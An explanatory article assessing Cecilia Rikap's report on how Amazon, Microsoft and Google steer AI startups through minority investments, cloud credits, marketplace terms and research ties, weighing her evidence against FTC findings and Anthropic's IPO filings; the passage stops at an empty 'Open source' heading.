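# Cecilia Rikap's Common Wealth report on Big Tech control of AI startups

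## The report and its idea of control without ownership

*Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* is a report by the economist Cecilia Rikap on the power that a few large technology companies hold over the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Common Wealth, a British think tank that studies who owns the economy, published it in May 2024. Rikap argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google steer much of the industry, and profit from it, without owning the companies that do the work. She calls this control beyond ownership. These three "cloud giants" are the largest sellers of cloud computing, meaning computing power and software that customers rent over the internet.

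Rikap works at University College London, where she is an associate professor in the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, according to The Nation's podcast interview *How Cloud Giants Wield Their Power Against Us All* (2026). She had already written *Capitalism, Power and Innovation*, a book on corporate power over knowledge. By early 2024, she thought the public debate about AI was focused on the wrong subject. Governments were writing rules on the risks and uses of AI models, but few officials were asking who builds the models and who earns money from them. In her view, competition authorities had not dealt with the question either.

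### The OpenAI case

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to leave with him. OpenAI reinstated him on 22 November. In Rikap's view, the affair made public what the industry already knew, that OpenAI had been a Microsoft "satellite" since 2019.

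In 2019 Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI, in return for privileged access to its large language models, the systems that produce text, and a chance to influence what it worked on. OpenAI, until then a non-profit, took on a "capped-profit" form that limits what investors can earn. After a further $2 billion, Rikap writes, Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models for a time and to build an application, ChatGPT, on the model it already had. Microsoft had the technology months before the public did and built it into its own software ahead of its rivals. It then committed another $10 billion, for a stake that Rikap put at 49 per cent.

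Rikap thinks this arrangement served Microsoft better than buying the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 served Google. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology, under OpenAI's name, to competitors such as Salesforce that would hesitate to buy from Microsoft. Because OpenAI looked independent, regulators paid less attention, at least until the attempt to remove Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could also say publicly that the new wave of AI favoured newcomers like OpenAI over established companies like his own.

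OpenAI fits the label "satellite" only partly. Its board did not need Microsoft's consent to dismiss Altman. An owner could have blocked the decision, whereas Microsoft could only make it very hard to sustain. The claim that Microsoft pushed OpenAI towards ChatGPT would be the best evidence that it directed the company, but none of the report's footnotes supports it. Rikap also compares OpenAI with DeepMind only on sales and regulatory attention. She does not weigh Microsoft's advantages against Google's ability to set DeepMind's research programme and keep all of its profits.

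### From share classes to app stores

Rikap builds the theory from a familiar case, the gap between owning a company's shares and controlling its votes. Many technology companies issue two or more classes of share that differ in voting power. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share none. At the end of 2023, Google's founders held 86.5 per cent of the Class B shares, which gave them 51.5 per cent of all votes. Class B made up only 6.99 per cent of Alphabet's shares, so the founders had a voting majority through a holding of about 6 per cent of the company (0.865 × 6.99). The practice has spread, according to figures Rikap cites from Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings. Fewer than 15 per cent of technology companies listed with two classes of share in the years up to 2005, compared with more than 40 per cent in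 every year of the 2020s.

Founders with extra votes still control their companies through shares. A multinational's headquarters controls its subsidiaries the same way. Legally, a multinational is a group of separate corporations, sometimes hundreds, that the parent owns wholly or partly and runs as one business.

Franchising lets one company control another without owning shares in it. The franchisor owns the brand, business methods, patented machinery and designs. It imposes these on the franchisee at prices it sets, and takes a cut of the franchisee's gross revenue. Global value chains, in which firms in several countries each make part of a product, work similarly, though the firms do not share a trading name. Only the leading company knows how the parts fit together and who can make them. Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual?*, gives the example of Luxshare, a Chinese manufacturer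 that took over some assembly of premium iPhones from Foxconn. Apple invested specifically to fit Luxshare into its production, and within months Luxshare was filling last-minute orders.

In app stores, the last example in the series, developers write the apps and bear the risk that nobody will want them. The platform company can decide how apps must work and how developers may charge, and collect a fee, because it controls the software through which apps reach users.

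A franchise contract sets out how to run the outlet, and a platform's rules set out what an app may do, but an AI startup that only rents servers doesn't have to agree to such terms. Anyone who treats the startup as a kind of franchisee therefore has to show how the cloud company would steer it.

### Intellectual monopoly and intellectual rent

In all these arrangements the stronger party holds something intangible that the weaker one needs, such as a brand, a design, code, data or know-how. Economists have long accepted that a firm with a new product earns extra profit until others copy or overtake it. When that profit comes from exclusive access to knowledge, data or code, Rikap calls it intellectual rent. Patents and secrecy can prolong it. Following the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, Rikap calls a firm that keeps prolonging it an intellectual monopoly. Over the long term, such a firm turns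 knowledge and data produced with many others into its own exclusive assets.

Rikap argues that machine learning makes a company's advantage grow by itself. A company with exclusive data trains a better algorithm, which attracts more customers, whose use of it generates more data. Unlike ordinary machines, which wear out with use, these algorithms "appreciate instead of depreciating", she writes. Customers pay for the service and help to improve it, but they never see the code, so they have little chance to learn from it. This account makes the process sound too automatic for today's language models, which do not learn from each request while in service. Their owner has to collect the data, have the right to use it and train the model again.

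To support the claim that such firms appropriate what others helped to create, Rikap gives a count of Microsoft's publications and patents from 2012 to 2021. Microsoft's staff wrote 88 per cent of their 15,170 scientific papers with people from other organisations, but the company shared ownership of only 518 of its 35,233 patents, or about 1.5 per cent. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a "knowledge appropriation indicator" of nearly 60. The gap is striking, but the indicator compares two different things. Anyone can read a published paper, and the count does not show how many of the patents grew out of the joint papers and how many came from Microsoft's own work.

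For AI startups, the theory focuses mainly on two instruments, corporate venture capital and cloud credits. Corporate venture capital is investment in startups by an operating company rather than a specialised fund. Cloud credits are computing vouchers that can be spent only on the issuing company's cloud. Microsoft used both with OpenAI, providing part of its investment as credits.

### What "control" can mean

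Rikap uses "control" for at least three relations, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. A company may direct another firm's decisions, such as what it researches, whom it sells to and what it charges. It may take part of the other firm's profit through shares, fees or the price of a service. Or it may be a supplier that the other firm cannot do without.

Control over a business, a financial claim on it and the business's dependence on a supplier need not go together. Alphabet's founders direct the company with a small fraction of its shares, while anyone who holds only Class C shares has a claim on its value but no vote. A bakery depends on electricity, but the power company does not choose its bread. A franchisor, by contrast, gives the orders, takes a cut and supplies the brand on which the business depends. Because franchising combines all three, it is a vivid model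 for Rikap's purposes, but perhaps too convenient.

Her 2023 article explains why she treats the three together. Rikap sees monopoly as a relation between those who have something and those who need it but lack access to it. The second group depends on the first, which can then set terms and collect rent. The weaker firms legally own their means of production but do not control them, and they accept this because it remains their best way of making money.

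The doubtful step in the argument is from dependence to direction. It holds only if the weaker firm has no alternative supplier and the stronger firm wants to use its leverage. An AI startup may be unable to operate without cloud computing but still be able to use competition between three providers to get better terms. In OpenAI's case, dependence is the easiest part to establish, since the company had trained and run its models on Microsoft's cloud since 2019. The claim that Microsoft directed OpenAI rests largely on its supposed push towards ChatGPT, which is undocumented.

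### The dispute with Morozov

Even critics of capitalism disagree about whether large technology companies live off rent. Evgeny Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, published in New Left Review in 2022, attacks writers who liken these companies to feudal lords. Its main economic target is the French economist Cédric Durand, who has also written with Rikap. Durand's concept of "intellectual monopolization" is close enough to Rikap's own that most of the objections apply to hers too.

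Morozov cites the economist Duncan Foley's comparison to the owner of a waterfall, who collects money from whoever needs the water and "need not lift a finger". He argues that Google's heavy spending doesn't fit this picture. Alphabet's research and development budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 alone. For Morozov, Google is an ordinary capitalist firm that produces search results, gives them away, and sells advertisers access to the people who look at them. The web pages it indexes still belong to their publishers, so a rival with enough capital could index them too, and a high cost of entry is not the same as a legal power to shut others out. He accepts that Google's stores of data do merit a discussion of rent. He also notes that Google, Amazon and Facebook have relatively fewer intangible assets on their balance sheets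 than other big corporations, because they have built so many data centres. And he faults Durand for leaving out the American state, whose military and surveillance spending helped to make Silicon Valley what it is.

Rikap's article appeared in the same journal early in 2023. She accepts the point about spending and builds it into the theory by describing the intellectual monopolist as a "proactive rentier", which has to keep investing in research or lose its lead. She gives the state a large role, including American funding of university research and the international agreement on intellectual property of the 1990s. She says IBM, Pfizer and Microsoft originally drafted that agreement. She also says there is no standard way to value a company's data, which weakens Morozov's argument from balance sheets. In her view, this goes beyond ordinary capitalism because knowledge no longer spreads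 from the innovator to everyone else, and growth suffers. Money also piles up unused; in 2020 Microsoft held cash and short-term investments worth 95 per cent of its yearly revenue.

The concession weakens her argument. A rentier that must invest heavily every year to remain one looks much like Morozov's ordinary firm with an unusually long lead. Rikap could still be right that the lead lasts because the company shuts others out, and not because it makes better products, but she offers no measure that would separate the two explanations. Morozov's argument is also incomplete, since a rival that can afford to index the web may still fail to win any users. The debate continued in *“Technofeudalism” and “Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism”* (2025), an article in the Review of Radical Political Economics that disputes both notions. The label matters little to an AI startup, whose cloud bill is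 the same whether the seller's income is called profit or rent. Its ability to switch providers matters more.

### *The Rulers*

Rikap's *The Rulers* (2026) extends the argument from AI startups to the whole economy. It draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open source, AI conferences and patents. Its main theoretical addition is the distinction between a chokepoint and a panopticon, which Rikap explains in *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), an interview with Green European Journal. A company has a chokepoint if it controls one market, and a panopticon if it can watch the information passing through a whole network and use it to plan what others do. Nvidia, which designs the most advanced AI chips, has a chokepoint but no comparable view of the wider economy, so Rikap does not count it among the rulers. Only Amazon, Microsoft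 and Google combine several chokepoints with the largest panopticon in the West. Nvidia is now trying to build its own cloud, which Rikap takes as a sign of the cloud's importance. The attempt is also a sign that a strong enough supplier can push back.

Reviewers have mostly praised the book. In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, a review for the LSE Review of Books, Tim Christiaens credits Rikap with describing what technology companies do to other businesses, when other authors had described what those companies do to workers, consumers and governments. Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), by the editor of a website on corporate power, explains that large companies in other industries accept a subordinate place because access to the newest cloud technology helps them extract more from their own markets. The editor also endorses Rikap's view that competition law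 is badly suited to power without ownership, and her call for a publicly run cloud.

Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* is admiring too, but it calls the thesis that the three companies can control nearly every organisation and nation that relies on AI "a bold claim". The thesis goes well beyond the 2024 report, and it is most plausible if "control" means dependence. Most of these reviews come from publications that already shared Rikap's politics, and none of them tests her evidence much. In Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026), the same editor, who is sympathetic to Rikap, notes that the growing use of AI for online search now threatens Google's advertising profits. This is the most awkward fact for her argument, because a lasting monopoly over knowledge should have protected those profits. However, search advertising is a separate business from the cloud,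 on which her case mainly rests.

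## Control through investment

In her Common Wealth report, Rikap argues that a large company interested in a startup's technology can get much of the benefit of buying the startup by making a minority investment. The investor learns about the technology before others do and may be able to influence the startup's research. It also has direct access to the founders, which helps if it wants to become a major customer or supplier too. A startup tied to a large company in these ways is less likely to become a rival.

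The evidence for that last benefit is weak. Rikap observes that most AI startups build applications and few develop foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that would compete with the big companies' own. But training such a model costs so much that few startups would try it, whoever their investors were. OpenAI and Anthropic did, with billions of dollars from the big cloud companies, and both now compete with companies that funded them.

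### Circular spending

Rikap also argues that the cloud giants can "double dip" by receiving shares for their money and then getting the money back when the startup pays them for computing. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, call this circular spending in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company pays $1 billion for 10 per cent of a startup, which agrees to spend $800 million of that on the investor's cloud. Supplying the computing costs the cloud company $500 million. It has paid out $1.5 billion and received $800 million, so it has spent a net $700 million on its stake, and that is what it loses if the startup then fails. An ordinary investor would have paid $1 billion for the same stake and would lose all of it. The cloud company also reports $800 million of sales that it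 financed itself.

So the investor gets back only part of its money, because computing is expensive to provide. In the example, it saves the $300 million profit on the cloud service, but only if it has spare capacity. If chips are so scarce that another customer would have paid $800 million for the same computing, the investor has given up that sale and saved nothing. The startup gets computing it would have had to buy anyway, but it can't spend most of the money with another supplier.

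One of the cloud companies in the FTC's study similarly noted internally that its partner's spending commitment carried little risk, since it could resell or use any infrastructure it built for that partner. Another listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, but the FTC's staff concluded from the documents that several companies may see the two as linked.

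### Rikap's map of investors

To show how far this kind of investment reaches, Rikap used Crunchbase, a commercial database of young companies and their backers. She took every AI company that received funding between 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and February 2024, and looked at its top five investors. She linked investors that had funded the same companies and kept the 150 that did so most often. An algorithm then grouped these into clusters that often invested together, and she labelled each cluster with the technologies developed by the companies it funded.

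Google ranked third by the number of AI companies it funded, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, which specialise in very young startups. Microsoft ranked tenth, and Rikap expected it to climb because it had just invested in the French AI company Mistral. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia held most of the places between Google and Microsoft. At least one large technology company appeared in every cluster except those for healthcare, which Rikap took as a sign that such companies are "controlling most of the AI start-ups' universe".

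Her data cannot support that conclusion. They count investments but do not show how much an investor paid, how large a stake it got, or whether it could appoint a director or block a decision. Each cluster is a group of investors, so one that includes Google may cover many startups in which Google has no money. The large technology companies on the map include Samsung, SAP, Tencent, Intel and Nvidia as well as the cloud giants, and these companies often compete with one another. Rikap also kept the investors that most often fund the same companies as others, which favours those that make many deals and will therefore turn up in many places.

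The number of companies an investor funds is a poor measure of its control over the AI industry. By that measure, Y Combinator would control more of the industry than Google does, and Innovate UK, the British innovation agency that also ranks in the top ten, would be one of the industry's most powerful organisations.

Technology giants made up about half of the investors in Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, according to S&P Global (2024). Its analysts found that such investors usually coexist without trouble, and that some startups benefit from their rivalry because each backer pays more to keep up with the others. Rikap, by contrast, describes Mistral as far from independent even before Microsoft invested, because Nvidia and Salesforce were already among its main funders. Assessing either view requires knowing the terms of the investments.

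### Two-thirds of $27 billion

Rikap writes that the three cloud giants, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised in 2023. The figure comes from the research firm PitchBook, via a Financial Times article. That article, *Generative AI boom largely funded by a handful of tech companies* (Hammond, 2023), reported that the three companies had "struck" deals amounting to two-thirds of that sum.

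SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2023) shows that the $27 billion covers only startups in generative AI, the branch that produces text, images and other content. The three companies' share was about $18 billion. Other counts of the year's funding are much larger. The Decoder's *AI startups reach record funding of nearly $50 billion in 2023* uses data from Crunchbase, the database Rikap used for her map, and $18 billion is a little over a third of that total. PitchBook's *Q4 2023 Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Report* puts venture funding for the whole field at $90.9 billion in 7,238 deals, which would make the share about a fifth. These comparisons are rough because each count defines AI differently.

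Most of the $18 billion also went to two companies. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI accounted for $10 billion. Amazon had agreed to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. If PitchBook counted these deals at full value, they make up $16 billion of the total. Rikap writes that the large technology companies do not concentrate their investments in a few startups. This is true of the number of deals, but almost all the money the cloud giants invested went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Her two kinds of evidence therefore describe many small investments across the industry and a few enormous ones at the top, and the case for control has to be made separately for each.

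### Accelerators

Kim and Widder (2025) provide better evidence on the small investments in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*. They also used Crunchbase, but looked at startups of every kind and at the investor's role in each deal. Many of the deals run through accelerators, programmes that give groups of very young companies money, office space, contacts and cloud credits. Accelerators account for 59.7 per cent of Microsoft's investments, 52.9 per cent of Google's and 25.6 per cent of Amazon's.

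The cloud giants were the only investor in 53 to 57 per cent of their deals and the lead investor in 66 to 70 per cent. Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia were the only investor in an average of 34 per cent of theirs and the lead investor in 44 per cent. These figures add to Rikap's map, which links investors that back the same company and so, by design, leaves out a startup whose only backer is Google. Such a startup is probably the most dependent of all.

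Still, the only investor in one deal may not be the company's only investor. Sole investors are also to be expected in accelerators, which deal with companies too young to have attracted anyone else, and a successful startup can raise money from others later. Kim and Widder say the three companies took part in $250 billion of funding, but this figure includes other investors' money. They also write that the three invest in over a hundred times more deals than the other four companies. Yet they count 2,968 investments abroad by the three, just over half of the total, and 80 by the other four, so the three made less than 75 times as many investments.

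The conditions attached to accelerator money are better evidence of control than the number of deals. Some of Google's programmes require startups to use Google's cloud and to take an "AI-first" approach. Amazon offers AI startups $300,000 in credits, three times what it offers others. These terms influence what a startup builds and which cloud it uses, though only at an early stage and only for startups that apply. The practice is older than the AI boom. Microsoft began its startup programme in 2008 and Google followed in 2012, according to *Funding the AI Cloud*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Google expanded its programme heavily from 2016 and overtook Microsoft around 2021.

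### Inside the large partnerships

Unlike Rikap, the FTC's staff had access to the contracts for the few enormous investments. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents. A year later its staff published their findings on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

Several findings support Rikap's list of what investors gain. The partnerships gave the cloud companies access to their partners' technology and research, and several included rights to test or sell some of it. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough to compete. Executives at another agreed that it made little sense to pay for both the partner's models and their own. At least one partnership allowed engineers to work inside the other company, and one of the firms called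 them "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

The staff reported less about how the cloud companies could direct the developers. At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that the companies had used these rights to differing degrees. The firmest constraint was on sales. In at least one case, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equivalent to those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. This rule resembles a term in a franchise contract, and of everything in the documents it is closest to Rikap's picture of one company running another.

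Public figures on circular spending show how much of a cloud company's investment in a startup could return as cloud sales. By the end of 2024, Google had invested or promised $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion and was due to get at least $4 billion back.

The FTC's staff had to conceal trade secrets, so they often wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming it, and readers cannot tell whether a given contract term applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. The staff also did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. The findings come from the largest partnerships of their kind, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of startups on Rikap's map, few of which would have had a model worth copying.

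### OpenAI

Rikap writes that Microsoft "owns 49 per cent of OpenAI". Press reports often gave this figure, but at most it described a share of profits. In December 2023, five months before Rikap's report came out, Microsoft said it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits. Reports put the limit on that share at $92 billion. In January 2025, the FTC's staff still knew of no public disclosure that explained the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

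Correcting the mistake helps Rikap's theory, because an investor with a right to profits and no shares is a much better example of control beyond ownership than one with nearly half the shares. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing and data to carry on the work itself.

Microsoft mostly had access and a claim on profits, with weaker means of influencing decisions. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024 as competition authorities took an interest.

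OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure in October 2025, and Microsoft's claim became a conventional shareholding. Microsoft put it at about 27 per cent, worth some $135 billion, though any shares OpenAI has issued since will have reduced the percentage. The agreement made that month also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft thus has a large financial interest and long access to the technology, but it cannot choose the company's board, which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints.

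### Anthropic

Rikap mentions Anthropic once, as a startup that former OpenAI researchers founded and Google backs. Since it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, Anthropic has become the best documented case of a cloud giant's investment in AI. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All of these shares are non-voting. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed two days before the listing, describes who does have votes.

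| Holder | Claim on the company's value | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Generally none |
| Google | 13.4% | Generally none |
| Founders, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its own class of shares | None | Elects and removes most directors |

Anthropic created the trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to help balance profit against its public mission. The founders' majority applies to the election of the remaining directors and to other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google have no say in choosing directors or in other shareholder matters, because their shares generally gain a vote only when sold to an unaffiliated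 buyer. The founders and trustees hold their power through shares with no claim on profits, so the phrase "control beyond ownership" fits them better than it fits Amazon and Google.

Amazon's financial claim on Anthropic is larger than its 14.6 per cent stake suggests, because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), notes with a principal of $6.2 billion convert into 1.84 billion non-voting shares at about $3.37 each, when new investors paid $83. Amazon can convert them only while its holding stays within 12 per cent of the company, a cap it could have waived for the listing but did not. (Its 14.6 per cent is already above the cap, presumably because the cap uses a wider count of shares.) About 293 million shares converted at the listing. The rest will convert at the end of later quarters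 if there is room under the cap. Otherwise, Anthropic will repay the notes in cash when they fall due. Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 per cent, still without votes.

These holdings give the two companies a large claim on profits. At the listing price, the holdings were worth about $308 billion, and the companies had invested roughly $51 billion.

Investors without votes can still apply pressure through the timing of their funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue and that Amazon can tie funding to computing capacity. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts. A revenue target gives a company a reason to prefer products that sell soon, even though it does not dictate what the company researches. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus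 that its cloud partners may learn things about its operations that help their own competing products, which is close to what Rikap said investors gain.

How much pressure Amazon and Google can exert through their funding depends on how badly Anthropic needs it. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before it listed, so it could afford to miss an investment payment. The computing would be harder to replace. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with Amazon and Google by 2036, about four and a half times what the two have invested. Most of that money will have to come from customers and other investors, so circular spending is a small part of the relationship compared with Anthropic's dependence on the cloud.

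## Control through cloud services, research and open source

A startup with five employees cannot afford a data centre or the engineers to run one, so it rents computing from a cloud company and pays for what it uses. Unlike Anthropic, which can negotiate its computing contracts, it pays the list price. In her Common Wealth report, Rikap accepts that renting makes it easier to start a company, but she objects that such startups are "born as endless rent payers".

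### From free credits to rising bills

Cloud companies often let startups use services free for the first few months. In 2023 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered ten machine learning services free for between one and twelve months, and it also gave startups cloud credits. Founders with free computing tend to build their products around the provider's own tools, such as its speech-to-text service or the AI models it hosts. If a startup wants to switch clouds when the credits run out, it has to rewrite the code that depends on those tools and copy its data across. If it stays, its bill grows with every new user. Rikap notes that software and datasets on the cloud are often cheap or even free, while processing power is expensive. Free tools therefore bring in money for the cloud company, because they run on its servers.

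Cloud credits cost the provider much less than their face value. Software can serve one more customer at almost no cost, and a small project uses a tiny part of a data centre that would be running anyway. Credits for startups that train AI models are an exception when chips are scarce.

Rikap adds that cloud companies learn from credits which projects to buy or copy. A provider can see which startups are using more of its cloud long before they publish any results. But Rikap names no startup that a cloud company found and copied this way, and a provider can't tell from usage records how a product works. The records are more useful for deciding whom to invest in. Her better example of a provider learning from a customer involves a large customer, OpenAI. Microsoft used OpenAI's computing needs to improve the systems on which Azure, its cloud, trains AI models, and then sold the result to other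 customers as a standard service.

Rikap put the cloud giants' combined share of the world cloud market at 65 per cent. Synergy Research Group's figure for the third quarter of 2026, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), was 61 per cent. This is probably not a decline, since Synergy's figures for earlier years, given in TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, were 61 per cent in late 2023 and 63 per cent in late 2025. The balance among the three companies has changed more. Amazon has fallen from about a third of the market to 26 per cent, Google has risen from 11 to 16 per cent, and Microsoft has 19 per cent. Their rivalry is more useful to a startup choosing its first cloud than to one that has already built on a provider's tools.

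### Selling through the marketplace

Many startups also sell their products through the cloud they run on. AWS's marketplace had 6,783 registered partners in January 2023, from single-product companies to IBM and Accenture. Rikap writes that Amazon "dictates every movement" of these sellers. By her account, it caps annual price increases, takes one to three months to approve a price change, supplies standard contracts and charges a 30 per cent fee on each sale.

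The fee is wrong for most products. In January 2024, four months before Rikap's report came out, AWS cut its charge to 3 per cent for datasets and for software that the seller runs as an online service (AWS, 2024). It charges sellers 1.5 to 3 per cent on privately negotiated deals. The highest standard rate in AWS's published fee schedule is 20 per cent, for software that customers install on servers they rent.

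The pricing rules are also less strict now than Rikap's description suggests. Sellers choose how to charge, and price cuts take effect immediately. Under AWS's current guide, a price increase for existing subscribers takes effect on the first day of the month after 90 days' notice, so a seller who announces one on 16 March can charge it from 1 July. This delay restricts sellers, but mainly for their customers' benefit.

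Marketplace sellers accept terms that companies renting servers do not, which brings them closer to Rikap's franchise model. But the terms cover how they sell a product and leave sellers free to decide what to make. Rikap also says most sellers depend completely on Big Tech for their turnover because they sell only computing services. She counts 2,374 companies with just one service on AWS, but these companies may sell much more through their own websites or rival marketplaces, and her count does not measure those sales.

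### How dependent the leading AI companies are

Even well-funded AI companies rely on the three cloud giants. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, found that ten leading generative AI startups used the giants' infrastructure and nine sold through their platforms. The sample was twelve startups, according to Euronews (2025).

Anthropic's stock market filings show such dependence in contract terms. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with the exit terms described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

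| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
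| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three cloud giants minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing. These payments come to $276.2 billion, about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure. That percentage understates Google's part, because the total leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031 for capacity on Google's own chips.

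Anthropic, however, has worked hard to avoid relying on one supplier. Its software spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It is also setting up its own data centres, which partners will build and run, and will pay $125.2 billion in rent for them over five years.

Having several suppliers helps Anthropic most when it is buying more. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments if its sales fell, while many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice. The SpaceX contract would be the easiest to drop, and the cloud giants would then supply a larger share of the remaining compute. SpaceX can also cancel on the same notice, so Anthropic cannot count on it as a permanent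 alternative.

Anthropic depends on the cloud giants for customers too. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google roughly 16 cents of each dollar sold this way in 2025. This is about five times AWS's standard rate for online software and about half of the 30 per cent that Rikap gives. Her figure therefore exaggerates what ordinary sellers pay, but she was right that selling through a cloud company can be expensive.

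The information that the three cloud companies get from the arrangement may matter more than the fee. Anthropic says they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and all three sell their own AI models. But they would lose money by turning against Anthropic. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, Anthropic's model, it would lose the fees and lower the value of its own shares in Anthropic.

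When Rikap wrote, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft prevented it from offering ChatGPT's technology on other clouds, while Microsoft could sell Meta's competing Llama models alongside it. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it would no longer be the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity, but it kept a right of first refusal. It gave up that right in an October 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The agreement let OpenAI run products such as ChatGPT on any cloud, but kept on Azure the service through which other companies build on its models. OpenAI's ability to negotiate an end to much of the exclusivity, even in exchange for such a large order, suggests that Microsoft did not fully direct the company.

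### Research

Rikap argues that the large technology companies also steer AI research, including work by people they don't employ full-time. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have hired more AI professors from American and Canadian universities than any other company, according to a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that she cites. Other senior academics keep their university posts and work part-time for a company, which pays them very well and gains access to their students and ideas. Rikap found such double affiliations with Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta at about 100 universities and public research organisations.

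Rikap's data cover presentations at 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020. She linked organisations whose researchers had written papers together, and looked at which ones connected the rest. For example, if Google publishes with a university in Toronto and another in Zurich that have never worked together, Google connects the two. In 2018–2020 Google and Microsoft connected other organisations more than anyone else did, and she infers that they could influence even organisations they had no direct ties to.

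Co-authorship shows who works together, but not whether the company, the professor or a student chose the subject. An organisation with many partners will look central whether or not it influences them, as on Rikap's map of investors. To show influence, one would need to know whether academics change what they study after they start working with a company.

Two other studies that Rikap cites come closer to showing control over research. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that Microsoft and Google had the most influence in AI research, judging by citations. Klinger and colleagues found that big technology companies' preference for methods that need huge amounts of data and computing was steering the whole field. But researchers may adopt these methods because they work, rather than because the companies prefer them.

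Rikap's evidence on gatekeeping is weaker. Google had nine of the 39 members of the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, which is a lot for one company but far from a majority. She also calls AWS's research credits highly concentrated. In 2018, AWS gave 387 credits to 216 organisations, including 49 to the University of California and 32 to Harvard. The other 214 organisations received few, averaging less than 1.5 each.

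The conference data end two years before ChatGPT, and the market for researchers has changed since. Researchers can leave a company much faster than a rival can build data centres, and *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, August 2026) cites new data showing that Google DeepMind was losing its hold on elite AI talent.

### Open source

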